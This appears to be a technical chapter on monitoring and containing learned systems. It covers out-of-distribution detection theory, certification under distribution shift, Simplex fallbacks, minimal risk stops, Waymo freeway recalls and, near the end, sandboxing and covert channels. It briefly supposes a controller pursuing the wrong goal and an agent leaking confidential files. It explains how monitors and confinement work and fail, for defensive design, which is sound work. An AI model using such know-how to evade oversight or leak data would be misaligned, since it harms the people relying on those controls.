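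Both faults appeared in Dario and colleagues' second experiment. In the thickest fog, the likeness monitor rejected about 95% of the images, although the runway detector was right on 71% of them. Under one kind of blur at medium strength, the detector was wrong on 38.6% of images, but the monitor rejected only 19% of all images and missed most of the errors. A benchmark that scored the monitor on spotting altered images would have rated it excellent in fog.

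Rejecting unfamiliar inputs may still be reasonable. A correct answer in thick fog may be luck, and a maker with no evidence about fog cannot ask an authority to rely on that answer. Dario and colleagues accept a high rejection rate for such images because they consider them rare. That defence is weaker where fog is common or stopping is dangerous.

The columns of the runway table are a better guide than a benchmark score because they count errors caught, errors missed and correct answers lost. Dario and colleagues adapted these measures from earlier work by Guérin and colleagues, but their simplified version counts every image equally, regardless of how much time the aircraft has to recover. An aircraft approaching at 70 m/s has about 80 seconds if the detector misses the runway at the far end of the approach cone, 3 nautical miles out, but about two seconds at the near end.

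To measure avoided harm, engineers would run the whole system through the same situations with and without the monitor, then compare the accidents, weighted by severity. They would also count accidents caused by needless alarms, such as a rear-end collision after a sudden stop. Torfah and colleagues did this on a small scale by comparing how far the taxiing aircraft strayed from the centreline with and without a monitor. Flagging a strange billboard that the model handles correctly prevents no harm, and it can cause harm if the vehicle brakes hard in response.

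Avoided harm is harder to measure than a benchmark score. Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues (2024) note in *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning Components* that it is difficult to tell when falling performance has become a safety risk if the right answers are unavailable during operation. Engineers therefore have to estimate avoided harm beforehand from simulations or labelled recordings, which may take a great many runs because serious accidents are rare. The estimate also depends on what the vehicle does after an alarm, so engineers have to repeat it if they change the fallback.

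## What can be proved about recognising unfamiliar inputs

The runway experiment tested the likeness monitor on fog, blur and noise that the researchers had chosen. An authority would also want to know how such a monitor performs in conditions nobody thought to test. Learning theorists have studied whether any detector can be guaranteed to work in such conditions, and the answer depends on what they assume about the unfamiliar data.

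### The task

The designer of a detector has samples of familiar data, such as images of dry streets, and no samples of unfamiliar data. From these the designer must produce a rule $h$ that accepts or rejects any new input. If a share $\alpha$ of the inputs met in use is unfamiliar, the rule's risk is its overall error rate:

$$R(h) = (1-\alpha)\Pr_{\text{familiar}}[h \text{ rejects}] + \alpha \Pr_{\text{unfamiliar}}[h \text{ accepts}].$$

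Detection is "learnable" under a set of assumptions if some algorithm, given enough familiar samples, gets as close as desired to the lowest possible risk in every case the assumptions allow.

In ordinary supervised learning, a model trains and works on the same mix of data, and theorists can prove such guarantees for any mix, provided the rules the model can learn are not too flexible. Detection has no equally general guarantee. *GradPCA* (2025) includes a short proof that, for any detector, there is some unfamiliar data on which it does no better than random guessing. For example, if a detector accepts 95% of dry-street images, the unfamiliar images could all fall within the range it accepts, and it would miss every one. *Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning* (2026), which treats detection as learning from positive examples alone, quotes a 1987 remark by Natarajan that arbitrary data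 can make any learning algorithm go wrong with probability approaching one.

Detectors that reduce each input to a single score can also miss large changes in the data. Many different inputs usually share a score, so their relative frequencies can change a great deal while the distribution of scores stays the same. As *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) explains, such a detector then flags the changed data no more often than it flags familiar data. A detector that scored only brightness would have missed the tape over the drone's lens for much the same reason.

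### Why a finite sample is not enough

Fang, Li and colleagues extended their 2022 impossibility results in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024). Detection is not learnable if familiar and unfamiliar data may overlap, because the best rule then depends on $\alpha$, and familiar samples give no information about $\alpha$.

Suppose grey, blurred images make up 10% of the familiar data and 50% of the unfamiliar data. If 1% of inputs are unfamiliar, rejecting these images causes errors on 9.9% of all inputs and accepting them causes errors on 0.5%, so the detector should accept them. If half the inputs are unfamiliar, rejecting them causes errors on 5% and accepting them causes errors on 25%, so the detector should reject them.

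Detection can remain unlearnable even if no input could be both familiar and unfamiliar, because a finite sample of familiar data is consistent with many boundaries. A thousand images of dry streets leave gaps between them, and a gap may contain dry streets that the camera never recorded or something unfamiliar. A tighter boundary is less likely to accept unfamiliar inputs but more likely to reject those unrecorded dry streets. The designer has no labelled examples of unfamiliar data to help choose between boundaries.

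Fang and colleagues prove this for sets of rules with a finite VC dimension. The VC dimension measures a set's flexibility as the largest number of points that its rules can split into accepted and rejected in every possible way. A finite VC dimension is normally enough for supervised learning, and neural networks of fixed size generally have one. For detectors built from fully connected networks, separated data are learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet that condition, but the number of possible one-megapixel greyscale images has about 2.4 million digits.

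Scoring detectors differently does not help, because Fang and colleagues prove similar results for AUC, a common benchmark score that measures how often a detector ranks a familiar input above an unfamiliar one. They also find favourable cases, such as unfamiliar images that clearly differ from the familiar ones in content and style. They advise designing different algorithms for different settings, because "we should not expect a universally working OOD detection algorithm".

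### Assumptions that make detection possible

*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) works out what several further assumptions would achieve, and distinguishes uniform from non-uniform learnability. Detection is uniformly learnable if one can calculate in advance how many samples will be enough in every case the assumptions allow. It is non-uniformly learnable if an algorithm always stops and probably returns an accurate detector, but the number of samples it needs has no fixed limit. An authority could write a uniform sample size into a test plan, but with only a non-uniform guarantee the maker would have to keep collecting data until the algorithm stopped.

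| Assumption | Learnable? | Fixed sample size? |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar and unfamiliar data do not overlap | No | No |
| They are more than a known distance τ apart | Yes | Only if the familiar region has a known maximum size |
| They do not overlap, and one of them has a smooth density | Yes | Only if the familiar region has a known maximum size |
| They do not overlap, and the familiar region is convex | Only with a single parameter | Only with a single parameter |
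| As above, and no familiar data are concentrated on the region's edge | Yes | Only with a single parameter |

Two cases show why a lack of overlap is not enough. In the first, the familiar data are spread evenly between 0 and 1. In the second, they are the same except that they skip a window one millionth wide, and all the unfamiliar data sit at a point $y$ inside it. A thousand samples from the first case have only about a 0.1% chance of including any from that window, so the detector will almost always receive the same samples in both cases.

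Let $q$ be the probability that the detector accepts $y$. If the window exists, the risk is at least about $\alpha q$. If it does not, the detector wrongly rejects about $1-q$ of the familiar data, because $y$ could have been anywhere, and the risk is about $(1-\alpha)(1-q)$. The larger of these two risks is smallest when $q = 1-\alpha$, which makes both equal to $\alpha(1-\alpha)$. If 10% of inputs are unfamiliar, no detector can guarantee an expected error rate below 9%, compared with 10% for accepting everything.

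A gap of τ between familiar and unfamiliar inputs solves this problem. The detector accepts anything within τ of a familiar sample, much as the kernel method described earlier accepts conditions near its anchors. No unfamiliar input can lie that close, so the detector can err only by rejecting familiar inputs, which it does less often as samples accumulate. But if the familiar region can be any size, it could consist of any number of distant parts, and no fixed number of samples would reach them all.

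When the region has a diameter of at most $R$ and the data have $n$ parameters, the proof gives a sufficient number of samples:

$$N = \frac{M}{\varepsilon}\ln\frac{M}{\varepsilon}, \qquad M = \left(\frac{2\sqrt{n}\,R}{\tau}\right)^{n}.$$

With this many samples, the detector has at least a $1-\varepsilon$ chance of rejecting no more than a share $\varepsilon$ of familiar inputs. For a gap one tenth as wide as the region and $\varepsilon$ of 5%, the formula gives about 155,000 samples for two parameters, 79 billion for five and $9 \times 10^{20}$ for ten. Fewer samples may be enough in practice, but for inputs like camera images the formula gives numbers too large to use.

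The designer can assume a smooth density instead of a gap between familiar and unfamiliar data. If the density of unfamiliar data changes gradually and is zero throughout the familiar region, it must still be low just outside, so small regions around the samples contain little unfamiliar data. If the density of familiar data changes gradually instead, familiar data thin out towards the border, and the detector can limit acceptance to places where samples are plentiful. Either way, the designer must know in advance how fast the density can change.

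If the familiar region is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points, then the convex hull of the samples lies entirely inside it. A detector that accepts only the hull therefore never accepts unfamiliar data, but it may also reject nearly all new familiar data. For example, a racing car spends much of its time near the limit of its tyres' grip, so a plot of its sideways acceleration against its braking and forward acceleration puts many points close to a circle. If nearly all the points lay exactly on the circle, the hull of any number of samples would miss nearly every new point. If we rule out data concentrated on the edge, the hull works given enough samples, but the points can still crowd arbitrarily close to the edge, so no fixed sample size is enough in every case.

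### Which assumptions an operating domain might meet

A domain written as a list of ranges is bounded and convex. The delivery vehicle's domain stays convex even with the braking inequality added. Excluding a region in the middle, such as the imminent collisions in the VCAS experiment, makes a domain non-convex. But a monitor can check written limits directly, so it does not need to learn them from samples.

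The theory matters more for inputs that nobody can describe in a table, such as camera images. The set of street photographs is bounded, because pixel values are, but it is not convex, because the average of two street photographs is a double exposure. Fog thickens by degrees, so no natural gap separates permitted fog from forbidden fog. Smoothness is more plausible for weather and light than for manufactured objects. A new road sign that looks nearly identical wherever it appears is more like the single point $y$ in the proof.

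A maker could instead promise to catch only inputs more than τ away from anything familiar, but would then have to show that the distance is meaningful. Pixel distance is a poor choice because a small camera movement can change an image more than a distant child entering the scene. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that the features inside a suitably trained network may better separate familiar from unfamiliar inputs. But a network may represent a new kind of object as a familiar one.

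These results all concern the worst case the assumptions allow. Garov and Chaudhuri think practical detectors may do better because real data and benchmarks are better behaved, but they acknowledge that their results do not fully explain that success.

### Certifying a whole batch

A large batch of new inputs contains much more information than a single one. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2024), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, a paper first released in 2023, proposed a method that uses the whole batch. Suppose that one hospital has scans with diagnoses, and a second hospital supplies thousands of scans without any. The learning algorithm examines both sets, then either rejects the second hospital's scans altogether or accepts them and supplies a classifier. It must have two properties, each with high probability:

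- Soundness: if the algorithm accepts, the classifier's error rate on the new data is at most $\text{opt} + \lambda + \varepsilon$. Here opt is the lowest training error of any rule in the chosen class, λ is a measure of how well a single rule could fit both hospitals, and ε is a small margin set in advance.
- Completeness: if the inputs at the two hospitals follow the same distribution, the algorithm accepts.

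The method is useful only if it is both sound and complete, because an algorithm could be sound just by always rejecting, or complete just by always accepting.

Klivans and colleagues' original bound allowed a constant multiple of λ, and later work sharpened it to the form above. Their main algorithm calculates the batch mean of each input parameter and of each product of up to $k$ parameters, and rejects the batch if any of these means differs too much from its training value. Otherwise it fits a polynomial to the training data and uses the polynomial's sign as the classifier.

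Comparing these averages works for rules that two polynomials can enclose tightly from above and below. The averages determine how far apart the polynomials are on the new data, so if the averages match, the polynomials stay close together and the rule between them can't behave very differently. With 100 parameters and products of up to four of them, there are about 4.6 million averages to compare.

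Completeness protects the maker from needless rejection only when the input distribution has not shifted. The algorithm may reject a hospital with slightly older patients even if the classifier would work well there. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) includes results for a "tolerant" version, which must also accept small shifts.

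### What λ measures, and why nobody can observe it

The formal definition of λ, the best joint error, is

$$\lambda = \min_{f}\,\bigl[\text{err}_{\text{train}}(f) + \text{err}_{\text{new}}(f)\bigr],$$

where $f$ ranges over the rules in the chosen class. It is small if one rule gives good answers in both places, and large if the same input needs different answers.

Suppose that 20% of chest X-rays at both hospitals show a certain shadow, which is always pneumonia at the first hospital and always an old scar at the second. The two sets of images look the same, so the algorithm accepts. The rule "shadow means pneumonia" makes no errors at the first hospital but is wrong about 20% of patients at the second. Any rule must misread the shadow at one hospital or the other, so λ is 20%, and the guarantee of an error rate of at most $0 + 20\% + \varepsilon$ holds. But the second hospital cannot tell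 that λ is 20%, because its unlabelled images would be the same if λ were zero.

Klivans and colleagues prove that every algorithm of this kind must depend on λ. Stavropoulos (2026) notes in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* that λ generally cannot be estimated without labels for the new data. If a hospital paid radiologists to label a random sample of the new scans, it could measure the classifier's error directly and would hardly need the bound.

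The bound is also loose when nothing has changed. The best rule then has the same error on the training data and the new inputs, so λ equals twice opt and the bound is $3\,\text{opt} + \varepsilon$. If the best rule errs on 2% of cases, the bound is just over 6%. Stavropoulos removes the separate training-error term with a criterion called shift multiaccuracy. For each rule, it compares the classifier's rate of disagreement with the rule on new inputs to the rule's error on the training data, without needing new labels. This lowers the bound in the example to just over 4%, but the λ term remains.

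### Neural networks and running time

*Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) extends batch certification to neural networks that predict a number, such as a distance. When the network has one hidden layer of smooth, S-shaped units and the training inputs are limited in size, the method's running time grows only polynomially with the number of inputs and the required precision.

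Depth is much more expensive. For a network of depth $t$ with the same kind of unit, the running time contains the factor

$$2^{O\left((\log(1/\varepsilon))^{\,t-1}\right)}.$$

With a 1% error margin, each extra layer multiplies the exponent by about 4.6. For a broader class of networks, the exponent in the bound doubles with each layer, so the corresponding factor is squared. Modern networks often have dozens of layers.

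The method makes no assumption about the new inputs, but it requires extreme training inputs to be rare and the correct answers to be bounded in some way at both sites. The researchers prove that some limit on the new answers is necessary. The guarantee covers only the model that the algorithm produces by a form of polynomial regression, so a manufacturer could not use it to certify an already trained pedestrian detector.

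Even simple models need assumptions about the training data. In *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026) studied halfspaces, which are rules that compare a weighted sum of the inputs with a threshold. With no restriction on the training distribution, certifying a batch is at least as hard as a long-standing problem widely believed to be intractable. But an efficient algorithm exists if, before deployment, the learner can request the correct labels of inputs it chooses.

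### Abstaining on single inputs

A vehicle has to decide about each image as it arrives, so rejecting a whole batch doesn't help. In PQ learning, which Goldwasser and colleagues introduced in 2020, the algorithm still studies an unlabelled batch of new data, but it produces a classifier and a selector that rejects individual inputs. The selector may reject only a small share η of familiar inputs.

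Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues give the sharpest known bound on how often the selector accepts a new input that the classifier gets wrong. To state it, they split λ into the training error and the new-data error of the best joint rule:

$$\lambda_{\text{new}} + \frac{\lambda_{\text{train}} + \text{opt}}{\eta} + \varepsilon.$$

If $\lambda_{\text{train}}$ and opt are both 1%, the ceiling is above 40% when the selector is allowed to reject 5% of familiar inputs, and a little over 10% when it is allowed to reject 20%.

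A stronger guarantee covers every answer individually. *Reliable learning in challenging environments* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2023) describes a learner that starts with a chosen class of rules and keeps those that fit the training data. For each new input, it answers if all the remaining rules agree and abstains otherwise. If the true rule is in the class, every answer is correct, even for inputs that look nothing like the training data. No learner with this guarantee can answer more often, because when two remaining rules disagree, either could be the true one.

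Suppose engineers assume that a camera works above some level of light and fails below it. In tests it fails at 5 lux and works at 20 and at 1,000. Every threshold between 5 and 20 fits these results, so the learner abstains in that range and predicts that the camera will work at 50,000 lux. If the camera fails at that level, which is bright sunshine, the assumption was wrong and the learner gives a false guarantee without warning. The engineers could add rules with an upper limit as well as a lower one. The learner would then abstain at 50,000 lux, but also at every other level above 1,000, including those where the camera works.

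The same trade-off is severe for neural networks. A class flexible enough to contain the true rule may also contain rules that fit the training data but disagree almost everywhere else. Some run-time monitors compare several trained networks, but this checks only a few of the rules that fit the data, so agreement among them does not prove that the rest agree. Balcan and colleagues leave open how to apply the full method efficiently to neural networks.

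In *Learning When to Stop*, Goel, Pei and Wang (2026) apply abstention to whole journeys. Their algorithm starts from recordings of an expert driver and finds driving policies that reproduce every recorded action. It follows one policy and uses a small set of the others as checks, stopping as soon as any of them would act differently. The algorithm rarely stops in the training environment, and in a new environment it performs nearly as well as the expert until it stops.

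To choose the checks, the method needs recordings of the expert in the new environment, but the expert's actions don't have to be recorded. A car trained on dry roads would need footage of someone driving through a blizzard. With a million candidate policies, the bound requires about 2.1 million recorded journeys in each environment to keep the stopping rate and the relative loss of performance below 10% with 95% confidence. The guarantee excludes anything that happens after the car stops.

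### What a certifier could use

The impossibility results rule out a promise to detect every kind of unfamiliar input, but they do not undermine a claim about one named condition, such as that a detector caught thick fog in tests. When a maker promises to detect unfamiliar inputs, an authority could therefore ask which inputs the promise covers and what assumption separates them from familiar ones.

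A batch test could help decide whether a system should start work at a new site, at least for models simple enough for the existing algorithms. Rejection would be a good reason to collect labelled data before going further. Some labelled cases would still be needed after acceptance, as the X-ray example shows. The test could not replace a run-time monitor, because acceptance would apply only to the average error, and only while later inputs resembled the batch. A classifier with a 2% error rate could still misread every scan of one rare disease.

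Makers may also want a detector to adjust its threshold in the field, for instance as summer turns to autumn. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) proves that, in an unlabelled stream, gradual change in the familiar data can look the same as an influx of unfamiliar data. A detector that adjusts to every rise in unusual inputs as if it were seasonal will learn to accept the inputs it was meant to reject. An authority would have good reason to require a check against labelled cases before the threshold changes.

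## Switching to a fallback when the domain ends

An alarm helps only if something trustworthy can take over. Safety engineers usually do this with two controllers and a switch, a design called Simplex. *GURU* (2026) credits it to a 2001 paper by the computer scientist Lui Sha. Engineers first used it to try out new controllers on safety-critical systems and to update control software while it was running, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025).

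### Two controllers and a switch

The high-performance controller runs the system during normal operation. It is uncertified and may be a neural network. The safe controller, or fallback, is simple enough for engineers to verify. A decision module monitors the system and passes control to the fallback when the system nears an unsafe state.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) emphasises that the two controllers don't have to do the same job. The delivery vehicle's main system has to drive through traffic to an address, while its fallback might only have to stop in its lane. An authority can then concentrate on the fallback and the switch, which are much easier to check than the network. Aviation engineers call this arrangement run-time assurance, and the standard ASTM F3269 describes how to use it to bound the behaviour of aircraft systems that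 are too complex to certify in the ordinary way.

The switch can act without information about why the main controller is about to put the vehicle somewhere dangerous. It would therefore stop such a controller whether it was skilfully pursuing the wrong goal or had misread a shadow.

### When the switch has to act

The fallback must take over while it can still rescue the situation. Let $S$ be the set of acceptable states, for instance those in which the vehicle is touching nothing. Let $x$ be the current state, including position and speed, and let $e$ stand for surrounding conditions such as the grip of the road. If $\phi(t; x, e)$ is the state after the fallback has been in control for $t$ seconds, the recoverable set is

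$$R(e) = \{\, x : \phi(t; x, e) \in S \ \text{ for every } t \ge 0 \,\}.$$

The main controller may keep control only while

$$\text{Reach}_\tau(x) \subseteq R(e),$$

where $\text{Reach}_\tau(x)$ contains every state the system could enter in the next $\tau$ seconds, and $\tau$ is the time the fallback needs to take effect. Without the allowance for $\tau$, the switch would act at the last recoverable moment, and the system would have left the recoverable set before the fallback did anything.

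Working out $R(e)$ is the hard part. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) sorts the methods into three groups: deriving a formula in advance, storing an approximate set, and having the system prove on demand that the fallback would still work. Engineers usually have to accept a set smaller than the true one, which is safe but sometimes triggers the fallback unnecessarily.

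### The fallback has a domain too

Engineers calculate the recoverable set for conditions in which they have verified the fallback, so the guarantee holds only if conditions at the moment of the switch are within the fallback's own operating domain. But a switch at the edge of the main system's domain happens because conditions are changing, and they may be outside the fallback's domain too.

Suppose the delivery vehicle is travelling at 14 m/s, about 50 km/h, and its fallback brakes at 3 m/s². On a dry road it stops in 33 m. On ice with a friction coefficient of 0.1, no vehicle can brake harder than about 1 m/s², so it needs about 100 m to stop. If the switch uses the dry-road figure and starts braking 33 m from a stationary lorry, the vehicle hits the lorry at about 41 km/h, even though every component has worked as designed.

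The fallback may also depend on whatever has just failed. The delivery vehicle's written domain requires a working data link to the remote operator, so if that link drops, the operator cannot be the fallback. If mud has covered the camera, a fallback that uses the same camera to find obstacles will work no better than the main system. A backup network similar to the main one may well fail on the same input, so engineers usually build the backup from different algorithms or sensors, as *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes.

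A fallback therefore needs a wider domain than the system it replaces, or the switch must happen before the main system reaches its limit. The second option requires detecting in advance that the limit is near.

### How far ahead the vehicle must see

Suppose a burst water main has flooded part of a dry street, and the delivery vehicle must stop before it reaches the water. The earlier braking formula, $d = vt + v^2/2a$, gives the distance it needs. Here $t$ is now the detection time, and $a$ is a chosen braking rate rather than the maximum the tyres allow.

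At 14 m/s, the vehicle travels 14 m in the one second it takes to detect the water and about 33 m while braking at 3 m/s², for a total of about 47 m. If the monitor takes another second to confirm its first reading, the total rises to about 61 m.

The specification in the earlier section required a clear view of only 30 m, which was enough for an emergency stop on clean asphalt but is too short for this gentler stop. With that view and gentle braking, the vehicle would have to slow to about 39 km/h, or to 31 km/h if the monitor takes the extra second. Braking at 7 m/s² would shorten the stopping distance at full speed to 28 m, but a van close behind may not stop as quickly, and where most alarms are false, the vehicle would usually be taking that risk unnecessarily.

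Regulators also have to choose such figures. UNECE's *ADS* (2026), a set of late amendments to the draft UN rules on automated driving, lists a deceleration of 4 m/s² in a table that also specifies fallback. At that rate, the delivery vehicle would need 38.5 m without the one-second confirmation.

A vehicle can cross some limits without such warning. Fog can form around it, and black ice looks like a wet road. In those cases the vehicle has already left its domain when the monitor reacts, so it needs a fallback whose domain includes the new conditions.

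### Minimal risk conditions

A road vehicle's fallback normally ends in a minimal risk condition, usually a standstill. The braking and steering that lead to it are called the minimal risk manoeuvre. According to *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026), ISO 34503 calls for this manoeuvre, or a handover to a user who is ready to drive, when the vehicle reaches the border of its domain. A manoeuvre that starts only at the border takes place entirely outside the domain.

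"Minimal" means the lowest risk available, which may still be high. A car that has stopped in the middle lane of a motorway at night may have had no better option. Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, collected nearly 30 reasons for such stops, from flash ice and dead spots in radio coverage to passengers interfering with the vehicle. They found detailed rules for entering the stopped state but almost none for leaving it. EU law lets a fully automated vehicle leave that state only after its own checks or an operator confirm that the cause has gone. An ISO standard always requires a human to be involved. Neither specifies what to do with a vehicle whose fault persists.

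Stopping is also not always the best response. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) argues that some faults call for continued driving with reduced abilities, and cites evidence that the timing of the manoeuvre and the way the vehicle stops affect safety. Kröger and Brettin describe proposals for small extra domains for such cases, such as one for driving more slowly in freezing weather. Like the delivery vehicle's 10 km/h mode in the rain, each would need separate evidence.

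### What the UN rules require

The rules that the UN vehicle forum adopted in June 2026 distinguish features that need a "fallback user" from those that do not. According to *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT, a feature that relies on a fallback user must check that this person is ready before it hands over control. If nobody is available to take over, or the person does not respond, the vehicle must bring itself to a "mitigated risk condition", the regulations' term for a controlled, safe state. Consumer Reports (2026), a US consumer organisation, described the draft as covering the safe management of domain boundaries, with a move to this condition "where necessary".

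Under the rules, a manufacturer must report a vehicle that fails to reach a mitigated risk condition when it needs to. According to SAE's *ADS* (2026), a proposal from April, the rules require no report if the vehicle reaches that condition but stops in an "unsafe place", a term the regulation does not define. An authority that relied on these reports could count a car stopped just beyond a blind bend as a success.

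China's mandatory standard, GB 44721:2026, applies to new vehicle types from July 2027. A level 3 car drives itself but may ask the person behind the wheel to take over. If that person fails to do so, the standard requires the car to carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre and to be able to change lanes while doing it, GlobalAutoRegs reports. A car that can change lanes can reach the hard shoulder, but the fallback must then judge gaps in traffic, which makes it harder to verify than one that only brakes.

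### A boundary made of cones

The Waymo freeway case also involved a moving boundary. On 6 November 2026, the day after three Waymo cars entered the closure on Highway 101, another tried to get past Highway Patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Highway 280 in San Francisco (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026).

Waymo's cars had entered freeway work zones before. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* describes an earlier recall of cars that had driven past ramp-closure signs. California's motor vehicle department told KQED that similar incidents on 18 May were followed by restrictions and corrective actions, and that the November incidents came after those measures. The state's freeway ban will last until Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem effectively.

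*Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that Waymo had offered freeway trips in five of its 13 operating areas before pausing them all. On 19 November the company filed two recalls, and Rivers reports that they cover all 4,488 of its vehicles. One concerns closed freeway lanes, and Waymo was still working on a remedy when Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) appeared. The other followed a collision in which a car obeyed a police officer's directions before something briefly blocked its view of the officer.

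A map can record a fixed boundary such as a city limit, but a road crew can close a lane in minutes and reopen it before dawn, so a car often has to detect the closure with its sensors as it approaches. At 29 m/s (about 65 mph), the formula above gives roughly 170 m for a gentle stop, or 200 m if the car takes an extra second to confirm the closure. If the car recognises the closure later than that, it may stop among workers and machinery, or in a lane with traffic approaching from behind.

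Waymo describes the fault as one in which a car may enter a closed lane and keep driving in it, which suggests that late recognition of the closure was not the main problem. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) divides the safety argument for leaving a domain into three claims: the vehicle reads the conditions correctly, classifies them as outside the domain, and then carries out the fallback manoeuvre. A car that keeps driving through a closure has probably failed at one of the first two. The paper suggests tracking how often a triggered manoeuvre ends in a minimal risk condition, but this measure would miss closures that never triggered a manoeuvre.

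Even experts' categories leave some cases uncertain. Kröger and Brettin list roadworks with special signalling among the difficulties inside a domain and incorrect marking among its limits, but a badly placed row of cones could count as either.

### Handing over to a person

A person can handle situations that no simple controller could, but needs time to take over. In a 2017 simulator experiment by Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton, 26 drivers took between about 2 and 26 seconds to resume control at 70 mph when nothing was urgent. The median was about 4.6 seconds for drivers with nothing else to do and 6.1 seconds for those with another task. At that speed a car covers about 190 m in 6.1 seconds and 800 m in 26. Allowing only the median time would leave half the drivers with too little.

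The UN's 2021 regulation on automated lane keeping gives a driver at least ten seconds to respond before the car starts its own stopping manoeuvre, except in an emergency. According to a summary by Lexploria, a legal database, the original version allowed the system only up to 60 km/h and only on roads with a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. At 60 km/h, a car travels 167 m in ten seconds. The system has to remain reliable over such a distance after it requests a takeover, so it must make the request well before its domain ends.

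Remote operators start with less information than a driver in the seat. After a stop, according to Kröger and Brettin, an operator has to understand the scene inside and outside the vehicle, establish that the cause of the stop is gone, and plan a way back into traffic. The operator may be looking after several vehicles, after hours with little to do, and may have incomplete data. Kröger and Brettin consider mistakes rather likely, though less so with experience. The delivery vehicle would travel 140 m at full speed even if the operator responded in ten seconds, so it has to stop by itself and leave the operator to decide what happens next.

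Taking the controls is also much quicker than understanding the problem. In 2009, ice crystals blocked the airspeed probes of Air France flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. The crew were the fallback, and one of the pilots announced within seconds that he had the controls. The aircraft stalled and hit the sea less than four and a half minutes later, although valid speed readings had returned within about a minute. French investigators found that the co-pilots had received no training in flying by hand at high altitude with unreliable airspeed, the conditions in which they had to take over.

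### When there is no safe stop

An airliner cannot pull over, so its fallback must keep it flying until it reaches a runway. The recoverable set must therefore account for fuel and distance as well as nearby hazards. A monitor that checked only for collisions could allow a long series of collision-free turns that left the aircraft out of range of any airport. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) addresses the equivalent problem in cars by checking whether each high-level command leaves enough budget to finish the journey and avoid forbidden areas.

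The same difficulty arises in intensive care when learned software adjusts the flow of a drug that supports a patient's blood pressure. If the patient is outside the software's domain and the software shuts off the pump, the pressure may collapse within minutes. Holding the last flow rate is usually better, but only for a while, because the patient's condition keeps changing.

No simple controller could look after such a patient indefinitely, so engineers would have to weaken the requirement. They would change "for every $t \ge 0$" in the definition of the recoverable set to "for every $t$ up to $T$", where $T$ is the longest time a nurse or doctor might take to arrive and take over. If $T$ is two minutes by day and ten at night, the recoverable set is smaller at night and the software has to hand over earlier, so the number of staff on duty becomes one of the conditions of the operating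 domain.

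## Confining a system in a sandbox

A sandbox leaves the main system running but limits what it can reach and affect, whereas a fallback replaces that system. Designers of a sandbox need to know what the system could do within those limits, but they don't have to predict what it will do.

Let $A$ be the set of all sequences of actions that the sandbox permits, and let $H(a)$ be the harm that a sequence $a$ causes. However the confined system behaves,

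$$\text{harm} \le \max_{a \in A} H(a).$$

The right-hand side doesn't depend on the system's decisions. If a separate mechanism keeps the delivery vehicle below 10 km/h, the vehicle cannot hit anyone at 50 km/h, however badly its network fails. The set contains sequences of actions because actions that are harmless on their own can cause harm together. Reading a confidential file does no damage by itself, and neither does sending a message, but an agent that can do both can publish the file.

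The hard part is working out what $A$ contains. Computer scientists have studied that problem since the early 1970s.

### The confinement problem

Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considered a customer who runs someone else's program on private data. Suppose a company uses a rented tax program on its accounts. If the program calculates the tax wrongly, the company has the wrong figures as evidence. If the program secretly passes the accounts to its owner, there will usually be no sign of it. Lampson named the task of preventing such leaks the confinement problem, and sorted the possible routes into three kinds:

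- Storage channels are files or other stored data that the program can write and its owner can read.
- Legitimate channels exist for a good reason but can carry extra information. A bill with 1,000 possible totals can convey about 10 bits.
- Covert channels are side effects that nobody intended as a means of communication, such as the program's effect on how fast the computer runs for other users.

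Even a slow channel can matter. At one bit per second, a 256-bit encryption key takes a little over four minutes to leak.

Total isolation would solve the problem by forbidding the confined program to call any other program. Lampson judged this rule "quite impractical" because even routine requests to the operating system can leak information. He proposed instead that any program the confined program calls must be either trusted or confined as well. The customer must determine everything that goes into the legitimate and covert channels, for instance by calculating the bill from a published price list. The operating system must enforce the customer's choices, if necessary by slowing the program down.

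Enforcement can take a lot of resources, so a customer may prefer to limit the covert channels' capacity and accept a small leak. Lampson doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in even a moderately complex system. A sandbox for an AI agent has to deal with all these channels and with direct damage, such as deleted files or unwanted payments.

### Least privilege and complete mediation

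Two years later, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* set out eight design principles for reducing security flaws, which nobody knew how to avoid entirely. One, least privilege, is that every program runs with only the privileges it needs for its job. Another, complete mediation, is that the system checks every access to every object, including during start-up, recovery and maintenance.

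Least privilege keeps the set $A$ small, and complete mediation ensures that $A$ is what the designers think it is. If a mechanism checks 99 routes to a database and misses one, $A$ includes everything a program can do through the missed route.

One of Saltzer and Schroeder's examples is a hardware check on memory access. A register holds the address where a program's memory begins and the number of locations the program may use. If the memory begins at 5,000 and the program has 1,000 locations, the hardware blocks access to location 6,200, whatever the program is for. Only a supervisor program may change the register, because a program that could rewrite its own limits would not be confined.

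They also recommend basing access on permission rather than exclusion, much like the restrictive convention for operating domains. People soon notice a mistake in a list of permissions because it usually blocks something legitimate, but a mistake in a list of prohibitions allows something it should block, which may go unnoticed in normal use.

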